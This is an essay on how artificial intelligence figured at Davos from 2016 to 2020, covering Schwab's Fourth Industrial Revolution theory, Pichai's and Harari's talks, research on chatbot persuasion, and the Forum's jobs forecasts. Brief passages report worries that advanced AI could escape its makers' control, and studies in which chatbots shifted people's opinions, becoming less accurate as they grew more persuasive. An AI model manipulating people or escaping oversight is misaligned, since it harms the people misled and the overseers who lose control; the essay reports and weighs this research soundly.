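# Artificial intelligence at Davos, 2016–2020: Klaus Schwab's meetings and the early public debate

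## How Klaus Schwab made AI a Davos subject

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss-based foundation that Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded in 1971 and chaired until 2025. Its member companies provide much of its money. Every January it holds a meeting in the ski resort of Davos, which most people now simply call "Davos". Chief executives, heads of government, academics, journalists and leaders of charities attend. The Forum convenes people and publishes reports. It makes no laws, and statements made at Davos do not bind governments or companies, so its influence depends on what attendees do afterwards.

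Between 2016 and 2020, artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work people once thought required a human mind, became a regular subject at Davos. Schwab told the guests that cooperation could steer the technology. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was more profound than fire or electricity, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that data would let a few rulers and companies manipulate everyone else. Panelists debated AI's effect on jobs and weapons that choose their own targets.

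The World Economic Forum (2015) had already discussed AI at its summer meeting in China in September 2015, in a session on what would happen if machine intelligence escaped its creators' control. A few months later, Schwab offered a theory broad enough to serve as the theme of a whole Davos meeting, with AI as one part of it.

### A fourth revolution, or more of the third

Schwab (2015) first published the theory on 12 December in the American journal Foreign Affairs. His article, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, said that the world stood at the start of a new technological era. The Forum released a book-length version five days before the 2016 meeting, whose theme was "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution", and advertised it in *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016). In the book, also titled *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Schwab (2016) admits that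 he and his collaborators had less than three months to write it. *Revolution Evolution* (2016), a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development, praised the book's brevity but called it a "breathless tour".

Schwab counts four industrial revolutions. In the first, from about 1760 to 1840, steam engines and railways mechanised production. In the second, in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible. The third was the computer revolution, from the mainframes of the 1960s to the internet of the 1990s. He dates the fourth from around 2000 and defines it as a fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies. One of his examples is bioprinting, which combines 3D printing with gene editing to produce living tissue.

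Schwab gives three reasons for treating this as a separate revolution. The first is velocity. He argues that change is now exponential rather than linear because new technology helps produce still more capable technology. The second is breadth and depth, since many technologies are combining and changing who people are as well as what they do. The third is systems impact, meaning that entire countries, companies and industries transform together.

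Schwab's evidence for a fourth industrial revolution is uneven. On velocity, he writes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, while the internet spread across the globe in less than a decade. But he also notes that 4 billion people, more than half the world, still had no internet access. On systems impact, he compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Their revenues were almost equal ($250 billion and $247 billion), but Detroit's three employed 1.2 million people and Silicon Valley's 137,000. That is roughly $208,000 of revenue per worker in Detroit and $1.8 million in Silicon Valley. However, this compares car makers with technology firms. It shows how few workers a digital business needs, but Schwab's own list places computing and the internet in the third revolution.

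AI appears throughout the book but has no heading of its own in the chapter on the technologies driving the change. The physical technologies in that chapter are driverless vehicles, 3D printing, robots and new materials. The digital ones are networked sensors, platforms such as Uber, and the blockchain (a shared ledger that no single user controls). The biological ones are gene sequencing and gene editing. An appendix describes 23 expected shifts, including implantable devices and smart cities, and two of them have AI in the title. Schwab expects biology to pose the greatest difficulty for social norms and regulation. The 2016 theme was not mainly about AI, and people who remember it that way are influenced by later years.

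Schwab acknowledged in the introduction that some academics and professionals saw these developments as a continuation of the third revolution, and he offered his three reasons in response. Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who advised the European Union, disagreed. In *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires With Its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, he argued that digital technology works by turning sounds, pictures and even biological systems into information, which networks can then recombine. Computers had therefore been blurring the lines between physical, digital and biological things for decades.

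Rifkin gave a similar answer on speed. Computer chips had been getting exponentially better and cheaper since the early days of Intel. The First Industrial Revolution had turned a farming society into an industrial one in under four decades, and Rifkin doubted that Schwab would have given the later stages of that revolution a new number. Rifkin's definition of an industrial revolution requires new forms of communication, energy and transport to arrive together, as the telegraph, coal and railways did in the 19th century. By that definition, the internet, renewable power and driverless transport belonged to a third revolution that was still under way.

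Rifkin had a stake in this, having written *The Third Industrial Revolution*, but his argument holds up. Schwab comes close to conceding it when he opens his chapter on driving technologies by saying that they all "leverage the pervasive power of digitization and information technology".

In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’* (2023), Ian Moll, an education scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, surveyed more than 320 websites and some 150 journal articles to find out which technologies people assign to the fourth revolution, then traced where each came from. AI research dates from the 1950s. The Perceptron, an artificial neural network that could learn patterns, dates from 1957, and the first digitally programmed industrial robot went into use in 1961. The "internet of things" goes back to the early 1980s, when staff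 at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a vending machine so they could check for cold drinks from their desks. Moll concludes that all these technologies evolved gradually out of the computer revolution.

Moll's history is useful, but his test for a revolution is too strict. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, half a century before the usual start date of the First Industrial Revolution, so a technology's long history can't rule a revolution out. The journal accepted Moll's paper in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so his judgement that AI had progressed rapidly without a revolution doesn't cover the systems that most people now mean by AI.

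Moll also applies a more demanding test in his 2022 article *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. He requires an industrial revolution to remake work, class relations and politics, as the factory did, and he finds no such break. Defenders of the concept accept roughly this standard. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Shaping a New Era*, in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes industrial revolutions as changes in the systems around people that go well beyond gains in efficiency. Nobody could have settled the matter by that standard in January 2016, because Schwab was mostly describing changes he expected.

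Rifkin has the better argument about the name, but it doesn't settle much about AI. AI can put people out of work or get out of control just as easily whether it is a late product of the computer revolution or an early product of a new one.

### Who should write the rules

Schwab's proposals for governing technology depend more on his claim that people can direct it than on how he numbers industrial revolutions. He writes that technology is "not an exogenous force over which we have no control", but elsewhere in the book he calls the coming disruption inevitable. He seems to mean that societies can't stop the change but can choose its direction, which would make the two statements consistent.

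Schwab wants these choices made through multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, academics and civil groups set norms together. He had proposed the underlying theory in a 1971 book. His newer idea is agile governance. In the essay, which General Electric reposted on its website as Schwab's *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2016), he argues that lawmakers used to have time to study an issue and then write rules from the top down, but technology now moves too fast for that and most regulators can't cope. He thinks they should adapt continuously, as software developers do, and work closely with business and civil society to understand what they are regulating.

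In the book, Schwab calls for more time for reflection and more resilient frameworks, which he says need not mean more or faster policy-making. He also describes two legal defaults, one that allows everything the law doesn't forbid and one that forbids everything the law doesn't allow, and tells governments to blend them. He doesn't address the hard question of which default should cover a powerful AI system.

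When discussing military and other dangerous technologies, Schwab calls for "legally binding frameworks" alongside voluntary norms and says the world will surely need treaties. But he expects regulators to keep falling behind, so he thinks that companies and other groups outside government may have to go first.

The Forum depends on these companies for money, which leaves it open to criticism. Moll treats the Fourth Industrial Revolution as an ideology that serves economic elites, with Schwab as its chief intellectual. He quotes the policy researcher Alison Gillwald, who ranked it among the "most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time". This argument is about motive. An idea that serves elites can still be correct, so Moll needs his separate historical argument to show that this one is false.

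A more practical objection follows from a point that Schwab's own book takes from a Forum council: whoever has the knowledge to operate a technology also has the power. A regulator who learns about AI by working closely with AI companies will know largely what those companies choose to explain. Schwab's remedy relies heavily on conscience. In a magazine column, Schwab (2018) told business leaders that they could no longer treat social unrest or environmental damage as someone else's responsibility, and asked for a "joint pledge" to make sure that society benefits. He was right to ask, but there is no penalty for breaking a pledge.

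The European Union chose binding law in 2024 with its AI Act, which carries fines, but the Act still uses the kind of collaboration Schwab describes. The European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, with contributions from companies, academics and civil groups. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements. This kind of collaboration looks much more convincing as a way to work out details when it is backed by law.

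### Could people control it at all?

Governing a technology assumes that people can control it. Schwab ends his book by calling the new technologies "first and foremost tools made by people for people", a line the World Economic Forum put in its press release. About a dozen pages earlier, however, he quotes four scientists, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who had written in *The Independent* that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

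Schwab doesn't answer them and moves straight on to OpenAI, which he presents as an interesting development and a sign that AI could empower individuals. OpenAI was then a new non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to work free of any need for financial return, though it set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

The appendix lists eight possible negative effects of AI in decision-making, starting with accountability and job losses. "Existential threat to humanity" comes last, just after "Falling foul of the algorithm", with no further comment.

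On 20 January 2016, a 55-minute panel at Davos, the World Economic Forum's *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), discussed how close machines were to simulating or overtaking human intelligence and what would follow. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. insideHPC's *The State of Artificial Intelligence in 2016* (2016) lists the other two as Matthew Grob, chief technology officer of the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Ya-Qin Zhang, president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

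Russell was unimpressed by the AI products of the day but worried about where the technology was heading. According to Science|Business' *Hope and fear over artificial intelligence* (2016), he called Apple's voice assistant Siri cute but said it only had a small library of prepared answers. He said self-driving cars followed rules without knowing the reasons for them, such as that people dislike being crashed into. He also described a program from the AI company DeepMind that started out knowing nothing about Atari video games and within hours played most of them at a superhuman level. He said a parent might be a little concerned if their newborn did that in an afternoon.

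He refused to say when general intelligence would arrive. Bloomberg (2016), in a report that Insurance Journal (2016) also carried, said he warned against forecasts based on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A few breakthroughs might be enough for general intelligence, but nobody can predict when they will happen. The appendix to Schwab's book includes a forecast of the kind he warned against, that processors will match the human brain's processing power in 2025 if Moore's Law holds. More computing power has helped AI progress, but matching the brain's processing power doesn't tell you when a machine will understand anything.

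Russell concluded that research on keeping advanced systems under control had to start immediately, even though the danger was not immediate. He compared the situation to learning that a giant asteroid would hit the earth in 75 years. The comparison is a little off, because astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, and Russell had just said that nobody could do the same for AI. If anything, the uncertainty strengthens his case, because waiting for a clear warning is a bad strategy when there is no date to plan around.

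Moore disagreed about the priorities. In Constellation Research's *World Economic Forum Highlights the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he likens existential questions about AI to worries about "grey goo" (runaway nanotechnology) and about aliens who pick up our broadcasts and come to get us. His school worked mainly on making narrow systems safe and reliable, and he pointed to the lives they could save right away, for instance by preventing car accidents. That is a fair defence of his school's work, but the comparison is poor because companies were already trying to build general machine intelligence, and DeepMind had openly stated this goal.

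The two industry speakers were more relaxed about control. Grob thought the opportunities outweighed the threats, and suggested AI could improve security by spotting unusual behaviour on a phone. Zhang worried about dependence. He said people might forget how to drive, and wondered whether they could still function if the systems failed.

Zhang's worry fits easily into Schwab's scheme, since a government can fund backup systems or require driving lessons. Russell's doesn't fit, because Schwab is discussing whether societies can choose how to use a technology, while Russell is asking whether a very capable machine will pursue what its makers intended. In an interview from Davos that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge posted on its website, Russell described this as a research question about giving machines values that match human ones, and distinguished it from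 the news stories about jobs. Even if every stakeholder at Davos agreed on what an AI system ought to do, engineers would still have to find out how to make it do that, and Schwab's book has no proposal for this.

### AI at the next four meetings

AI stayed on the programme after 2016, whatever the official theme was.

| Year | Theme of the meeting | AI at the meeting or soon after |
|---|---|---|
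| 2016 | Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution | The panel on the state of AI |
| 2017 | Responsive and Responsible Leadership | A session on AI as a help to workers; the Forum opens a technology centre in San Francisco that year |
| 2018 | Creating a Shared Future in a Fractured World | Theresa May, the British prime minister, devotes much of her speech to technology and AI |
| 2019 | Globalization 4.0 | The Forum's Global AI Council holds its first meeting in May |
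| 2020 | Stakeholders for a Cohesive and Sustainable World | Pichai and Harari both speak about AI |

The 2017 session came close to producing an official position. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017) reports that the experts on stage agreed that AI must augment human capability and never replace it, and that discussion of ethics and law must begin early in a technology's development.

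The San Francisco body was the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which the Forum intended to support with a network of affiliated centres around the world. The centre grew out of the work on Schwab's second book on the subject, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade to the Way We* (2018). Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote the foreword to Schwab's book.

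Theresa May told the 2018 meeting that Britain wanted to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of AI, and that it would join the Forum's planned council on the subject. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, chaired the council when it met the following year.

By 2019, the term "fourth industrial revolution" was in use well beyond Switzerland. Schwab (2019), in *Foreword*, quotes the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, who had promised a few months earlier that India would not miss that revolution as it had missed the first two under colonial rule.

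## Sundar Pichai's optimism and Yuval Noah Harari's warning about data

On 24 January 2018, Sundar Pichai and Yuval Noah Harari both spoke at Davos, in separate sessions. Pichai had run Google since 2015. Harari taught history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and had written two bestsellers, *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. Both expected AI to change human life more than almost any earlier invention. Pichai talked mostly about its useful applications, while Harari focused on the harm its owners could do with it. Both returned in January 2020 and made much the same arguments.

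### "More profound than electricity or fire"

Schwab interviewed Pichai on stage. *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (World Economic Forum, 2018) quotes Pichai calling AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and "something more profound than electricity or fire". He had already used the line on 19 January at a town hall run by the television channel MSNBC and the technology site Recode. Morris (2018) also covered the town hall in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*. In Android Authority's version of the quote, he sounds more offhand ("more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire") and adds that fire kills people too.

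Pichai's main reason for optimism, as reported in 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai on Google being a global, but local company* (2018), was that many of the world's problems come from limited resources, and AI might ease situations where one side can only gain what another loses. He gave education and clean, cheap energy as examples. He also recalled that when he was a child in India, his family waited five years for a telephone. It changed their lives, and he expected AI to do the same for others.

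It's a good story about a technology reaching people who had nothing like it, but it falls far short of showing that AI is "more profound than fire". One possible meaning of the phrase is economic size, and the evidence for that would be rising output per worker across whole economies, or the cheap energy Pichai hoped for. This is hard to check quickly, because electricity took about four decades after the first public power stations to transform factory work.

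Pichai seems to have compared AI to fire and electricity because of its connection to intelligence. In 2023 he explained that AI gets to the essence of what intelligence is. Prakash (2023) reports the remark in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, and according to the headline, he had been saying the same thing for years. Fire and electricity can't invent anything, but if AI can do research, it could help produce the next technology as important as electricity, and the comparison starts to look reasonable. Pichai had little evidence of this in 2018, but there is much more now. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cite AI scores on research-level mathematics problems that rose from 1% in June 2024 to 41% in December 2025.

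Pichai conceded in 2018 that the risks were "important". He wanted developers to think about safety "from day one". He also wanted countries to cooperate on AI, including on keeping it out of weapons, as they had on climate in the Paris agreement. That agreement is a weaker model than it sounds, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The American president had also announced seven months earlier that the United States would leave it.

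By 2020 Pichai was asking for regulation outright. In a Financial Times article that January, quoted by the technology site Verdict, he wrote that AI was "too important not to" regulate. Drozdiak (2020) reports in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’* that on 20 January Pichai told an audience in Brussels that some existing laws, such as Europe's privacy rules, would serve as a foundation, while self-driving cars would need new ones. He asked for a "proportionate approach" that weighed harms against opportunities. The Associated Press report on PBS, *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), noted that he made no specific proposals and suggested that Google might be hoping to head off a broader crackdown. That may well be true, but a company with a selfish reason for requesting rules can still be right that there should be some.

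Two days later, again with Schwab at Davos, he repeated the claim in a slightly softer form. BNN Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) quotes him as calling AI "one of the most profound things we're working on as humanity". He gave facial recognition as an example of a technology with good and bad uses, since it can find missing people or serve mass surveillance.

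Pichai said less about who holds the data. His 2018 interview opened with an anecdote about a prime minister who counted only five real global powers, three of them countries and the fourth Google. When data ownership came up, Pichai answered that Google relied on its users' trust, which was easy to lose. A video clip in CNN's *Google CEO* includes the line "Data belongs to the user". Harari's talk that afternoon was about data ownership.

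### Land, machines, data

Harari gave the talk *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018) at the Forum. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) presents his argument as a short history of property. Land was once the most important asset, and owning it divided people into aristocrats and commoners. Machinery then replaced land and divided them into capitalists and workers. Now the key asset is data, and if too few people control it, humanity "will split into species", because those who own the data will be able to redesign living things, including themselves.

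Harari argued that data is this important because it can reveal what people feel and how they will choose. He summarized modern biology as "organisms are algorithms," meaning that feelings and choices come from biochemical processes and that a computer with enough measurements could learn to predict them. The Soviet KGB could follow someone all day without knowing what they felt. Harari, who spent years denying to himself that he was gay, said an algorithm tracking a person's eye movements and blood pressure online would detect this.

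Harari argued that democracies in the 20th century spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships tried to process everything in one place and did it badly. AI might make centralized processing the more efficient approach. He called the possible result a digital dictatorship, a regime that uses such information to monitor and control everyone all the time. His argument assumes that the dictator's data is accurate, but officials in a dictatorship have good reasons to falsify what they report.

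Harari wanted governments to regulate the ownership of data but didn't know how, because data, unlike land, can be copied and moved anywhere in seconds. He rejected nationalising data, since that would only hand the power of big companies to governments he didn't trust either.

### B x C x D = AHH!

In a speech on 23 January 2020, Harari listed technological disruption alongside nuclear war and ecological collapse as a threat to the human species. The Forum published the speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020). The disruption he described included a "useless class" of people without work. He summarized the danger to people's freedom in an equation, B x C x D = AHH!, where B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data and AHH is the ability to hack humans. A hackable human is someone whose feelings and choices an outsider can predict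 and manipulate.

Harari illustrated his formula by imagining North Korea in twenty years' time, where everyone has to wear a bracelet that measures blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. Someone could clap and smile while listening to the leader's speech on the radio, but the state would detect their anger and send them to a labour camp the next day. In this example, D is the data from the bracelets, C is the computing power to process millions of people's readings at once, and B is the biological knowledge needed to recognise anger from a pulse and brain activity.

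The quantities have no units, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula. The multiplication still matters, because a product is small if any one term is close to zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that a society that couldn't stop progress in biology or computing could still protect itself by limiting the data.

The weakest term is B. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan criticizes Harari's pandemic version of the bracelet story. She argues that nobody can infer emotions from bodily measurements without context, since an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster. Adding more measurements, or watching the face, doesn't fix this. She also points out that Harari wrote in *Homo Deus* that the era of helplessness against natural epidemics was probably over, which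 counts against him as a forecaster.

Narayanan is right that a pulse is not a feeling, but Harari's North Korean police have some context, because they know what was on the radio. They also don't need to be right, because a regime that sends people to camps over a false reading is no better than one that reads them correctly. Narayanan herself worries about employers and police trusting algorithms that don't work. Her points about biology have held up better than her confidence about the limits of AI, which many experts shared in 2022.

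Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested something close to the bracelet scenario on a small scale. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others. Before participants knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their data.

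The result may not support Harari, because the researchers changed two things at once. With sensing on, the chatbot received both the signals and an instruction to infer the person's state and choose a tone to match; with sensing off, it received neither. A question mark appeared in 68% of its replies with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. It may have been more convincing because it was more assertive, which doesn't require a sensor. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether it read anyone's emotions correctly, and their sample of 24 people was very small.

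### Does knowing more about someone make them easier to persuade?

Harari said in 2020 that a system that understands us better than we do "can predict our feelings and decisions, can manipulate our feelings and decisions". He moves quickly from prediction to manipulation, but they are different skills. A doctor can predict that a patient will keep smoking and still be unable to prevent it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group. To personalise the argument, they gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine personal details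 such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than one point.

That is much smaller than the effect the models had without it. With no instruction except to be as persuasive as possible, they moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to pack the conversation with facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion also helped, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after people talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

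Newer models are also very persuasive. Chen and colleagues tested seven from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, conversations with chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The comparison slightly favored the chatbots, which typically wrote about 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether personal data made the chatbots more persuasive.

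*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) offers some support for tailoring messages to the reader. AI-written charity appeals that matched the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a manipulator with inaccurate data about people may do worse than one with no data.

None of these experimenters had the data Harari was describing, a person's whole medical history and years of their private behaviour. Such data might make a much bigger difference. For now, though, AI can persuade people quite well without knowing much about them. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. If that holds up, the power to persuade may spread to many people instead of being concentrated among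 those with the most data.

### Control without mind-reading

Harari also warned about data colonies, countries that outsiders control through data about their people instead of by sending soldiers. He asked his audience to imagine that someone in San Francisco or Beijing knows the medical and sexual history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, along with their corrupt dealings. Whoever had this information could blackmail people on a large scale without being able to predict their feelings, so the small effects of personalisation in the experiments don't count against his argument. His economic version, in which a few technology hubs take the wealth and other countries go bankrupt, is a separate claim about trade and has little to do with secrets.

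Surveillance doesn't need much biological data. The best-documented example is Xinjiang in western China, where police have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, cameras and officers' phones. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app and found that it directed officers to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. The authorities detained many of the people the system flagged. They also collected DNA and iris scans, but to identify people rather than to read their feelings.

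Harari was right that a state could use data to monitor and punish a whole population. Part of this had already happened in Xinjiang when he described what North Korea might be like in twenty years. But the rules in Xinjiang were crude, and biology was mostly irrelevant. His equation suggests that a digital dictatorship must be able to hack minds, but a list of suspicious habits and a large police force are enough.

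Harari also expected people in free countries to lose control more quietly, by handing their decisions to algorithms without anyone having to hack them. Billions of people already let Facebook choose their news and Netflix choose their films. Later, he said, algorithms might decide who gets a job or a loan, and nobody would be able to explain the decision.

Harari made two qualifications that his critics tend to miss. He said he wasn't talking about robots rebelling against humans, because "far more primitive AI" was enough to upset the world. He also sounded a lot like Schwab when he said that "technology is never deterministic", since people had used the same industrial technology to build both liberal democracies and fascist dictatorships.

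### Ren Zhengfei's answers

Two days before that speech, Harari had shared a stage with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted the previous year. According to Huawei's transcript, *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), Ren said that technology was good, and that people had once feared textile machines and trains but got over it. He added that atomic science had produced a bomb but also electricity and radiation therapy. He said Huawei worked only on "weak AI" for closed systems with clear rules, such as mines, and that if AI widened the gap between rich and poor, that was a matter for policy and law.

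The fear of factories faded partly because people passed laws about them, so the history is less comforting than Ren made it sound. Harari instead replied that everyone understood a nuclear war would end the world, which helped enemies agree on rules. With AI, many people think, "with some good reason", that they can win the race, so they have less cause to stop. This also counts against Pichai's prediction to Schwab the next day that countries would feel a "common gravitational pull" towards shared rules, as with the climate.

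The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked Ren directly whether Huawei knew people better than they knew themselves. Ren didn't dismiss Harari's idea, saying, "We do not rule out this possibility," in the translation in Axios' *Huawei CEO at Davos* (2020). He then talked about remote-controlled mining without answering the question. He was firmer that electronics would not enter people's minds in the next twenty or thirty years, and Harari agreed that cyborgs were unlikely that soon.

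When someone in the audience asked what power ordinary people had left, Ren said that better education would keep them in charge. Harari suggested that engineers build tools that watch governments for corruption, and an "anti-virus for the mind" that warns people of attempts to manipulate them. There is now some evidence on the second idea. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which brief warnings helped people resist a chatbot that was trying to change their political beliefs. Wei and colleagues got a less encouraging result. After they told people about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that it moved their opinions any less. Because the announcement always came halfway through, tiredness could explain part of the change.

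### Bad use, or too much data in one place?

Pichai and Harari agreed that AI could do great good, that it was dangerous and that countries had to cooperate, but they disagreed about when the danger began. Pichai thought it began when someone misused a good tool, so the remedy was rules about use. Harari thought a company or state became dangerous earlier, once it had gathered enough data to have power over everyone else, whatever it intended to do with the data.

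Pichai's own example, facial recognition, supports Harari's warning. A camera network that can find a missing child in a crowd can also find a dissident, and by the time anyone misuses it, the cameras and the database are already in place. Google seems to have understood this. Pichai said in Brussels that the company had chosen not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service, which limits the tool itself as well as its use. Google had also pledged in 2018 not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms, but a company can drop a promise about use whenever it wants, and Google dropped this one in 2025.

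Drozdiak notes that when Pichai spoke in Brussels, Google faced a federal inquiry in the United States over its collection of medical records from millions of Americans, which it used to design AI software. That software might save lives. In the same speech, Pichai mentioned a Google algorithm that could spot breast cancer more accurately than doctors. Strict limits on data would make some of this work harder. Harari admitted that the same knowledge could provide "much better healthcare", but he never said how much of it he would give up.

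The evidence on persuasion supports Pichai's emphasis on how AI is used more than Harari's warning about data, since the models in the experiments achieved most of their persuasive effect without personal data. Privacy law wouldn't stop a chatbot from persuading people with a stream of confident, partly false claims, so somebody would have to regulate what the chatbot does.

Pichai's position has barely changed since. CBS News' 2023 *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* paraphrases him as saying that AI will be as good or as evil as human nature allows. In a later podcast, summarised in Speak AI's *#471*, he again said that AI's impact could surpass electricity's, and described it as a way to multiply human productivity.

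Harari has since moved beyond his warning about data. At Davos in January 2026, he told leaders that AI is an agent that can make its own decisions, not just another tool, according to a transcript on TubeScript. This is closer to Stuart Russell's 2016 concern than to Harari's B x C x D formula, because controlling the data doesn't guarantee control over an agent trained on it.

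## Jobs: the forecasts made at Davos and what happened

The World Economic Forum attached numbers and dates to its claims about jobs, which makes them the easiest part of the Davos debate to check. Its best-known forecast, in *The Future of Jobs* (2016), was that 15 large economies would lose up to 7.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 and gain about 2 million. The Forum released the report two days before the 2016 meeting opened.

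### Where the five million came from

In the first half of 2015 the Forum surveyed 371 companies, which together employed more than 13 million people. It aimed to survey the 100 largest employers in each industry. The respondents, nearly half of whom were heads of personnel, estimated how much each kind of job in their industry would grow or shrink by 2020.

The Forum converted these percentages into jobs by multiplying them by the number of people doing each kind of work. The companies expected office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4.91%. About 96.9 million people had such jobs, so this meant 4.76 million losses, two-thirds of all the expected losses. The companies expected computing and mathematical jobs to grow by 3.21%, but only 12.6 million people had those, so the expected gain was about 405,000. The net total was therefore negative even though most industries expected modest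 growth.

The World Economic Forum's press release *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) put the 15 economies' share of the world's workforce at 65%, or about 1.86 billion people. A net loss of 5.1 million jobs is 0.27% of that, or one job in 365. But the Forum had no comparable data for China's 770 million workers, and the job categories in its chart add up to only 1.08 billion people, so it seems to have left China out of the calculation. Without China, the loss is about 0.5% over five years, or one job in 210. The Forum also gave forecasts for only 12 of its 19 job categories, leaving out farming, transport, health care and restaurants, among others.

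That is a tiny change to predict from a survey of personnel directors, and the sign could easily have gone the other way.

Press coverage blamed machines for the predicted job losses. Dawn's headline was *Robots to make 5m jobless by 2020*, and The Register's *Robots. Machine learnin', 3D-printin' AI robots* attributed all 7.1 million losses to them. But when the World Economic Forum asked companies for the top trends affecting their industries, 44% named changing work environments and flexible working, 9% named robots and self-driving vehicles, and 7% named AI. The companies expected robotics to raise employment by 1.36% and AI to lower it by 1.56%. They expected the largest fall, 2.69%, to come from geopolitical instability. The Forum concluded that the companies didn't think AI would be advanced enough by 2020 to affect employment widely.

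The headlines were partly right, because the companies did expect ordinary digital technology, such as mobile internet and data analysis, to eliminate a lot of office work. The World Economic Forum also encouraged the misreading. Its own article, *5 million jobs to be lost by 2020*, opens with AI and robotics beneath a photograph of a robot's hand.

### How much work could machines do?

In his book on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Schwab describes two opposing effects of technology on employment. In the destruction effect, machines replace workers, who become unemployed or have to use their skills elsewhere. In the capitalization effect, demand for new goods and services creates new occupations and even new industries. Schwab thinks the outcome depends on how soon and by how much the second effect overtakes the first.

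Schwab sees some reason for optimism in the history of farming, which employed 90% of American workers at the start of the 19th century and employs less than 2% today. That decline happened without mass unemployment. But he worries that the new industries are creating fewer jobs. He cites an Oxford estimate that only 0.5% of American workers were in industries that hadn't existed in 2000, whereas new industries had supplied about 8% of new jobs in the 1980s. His wording compares a share of all workers with a share of new jobs, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

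Schwab's evidence for the destruction effect is a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford. They ranked 702 occupations by how likely computers were to take them over. With the help of other researchers, they judged 70 of the occupations by hand, then trained an algorithm to rate the rest from descriptions of the required skills. They found that 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a more than 70% chance of being automated, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

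In a 2016 OECD working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and auditing clerks a 98% risk of automation, but Arntz and her colleagues found in a survey of workers' tasks that only 24% of these clerks could do their job without group work or talking to people face to face. They estimated the risk from each worker's tasks and found that 9% of American jobs were highly automatable, the same as the average across 21 countries.

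The task-based method is better because employers automate tasks rather than whole occupations. But its low estimate depends on the assumption that machines are bad at tasks involving other people. That was sensible in 2016 but is much weaker now that companies use chatbots to talk to their customers. Both studies estimated what machines could do, not unemployment. Employers might find the machines too expensive, or hire the same people to do something else.

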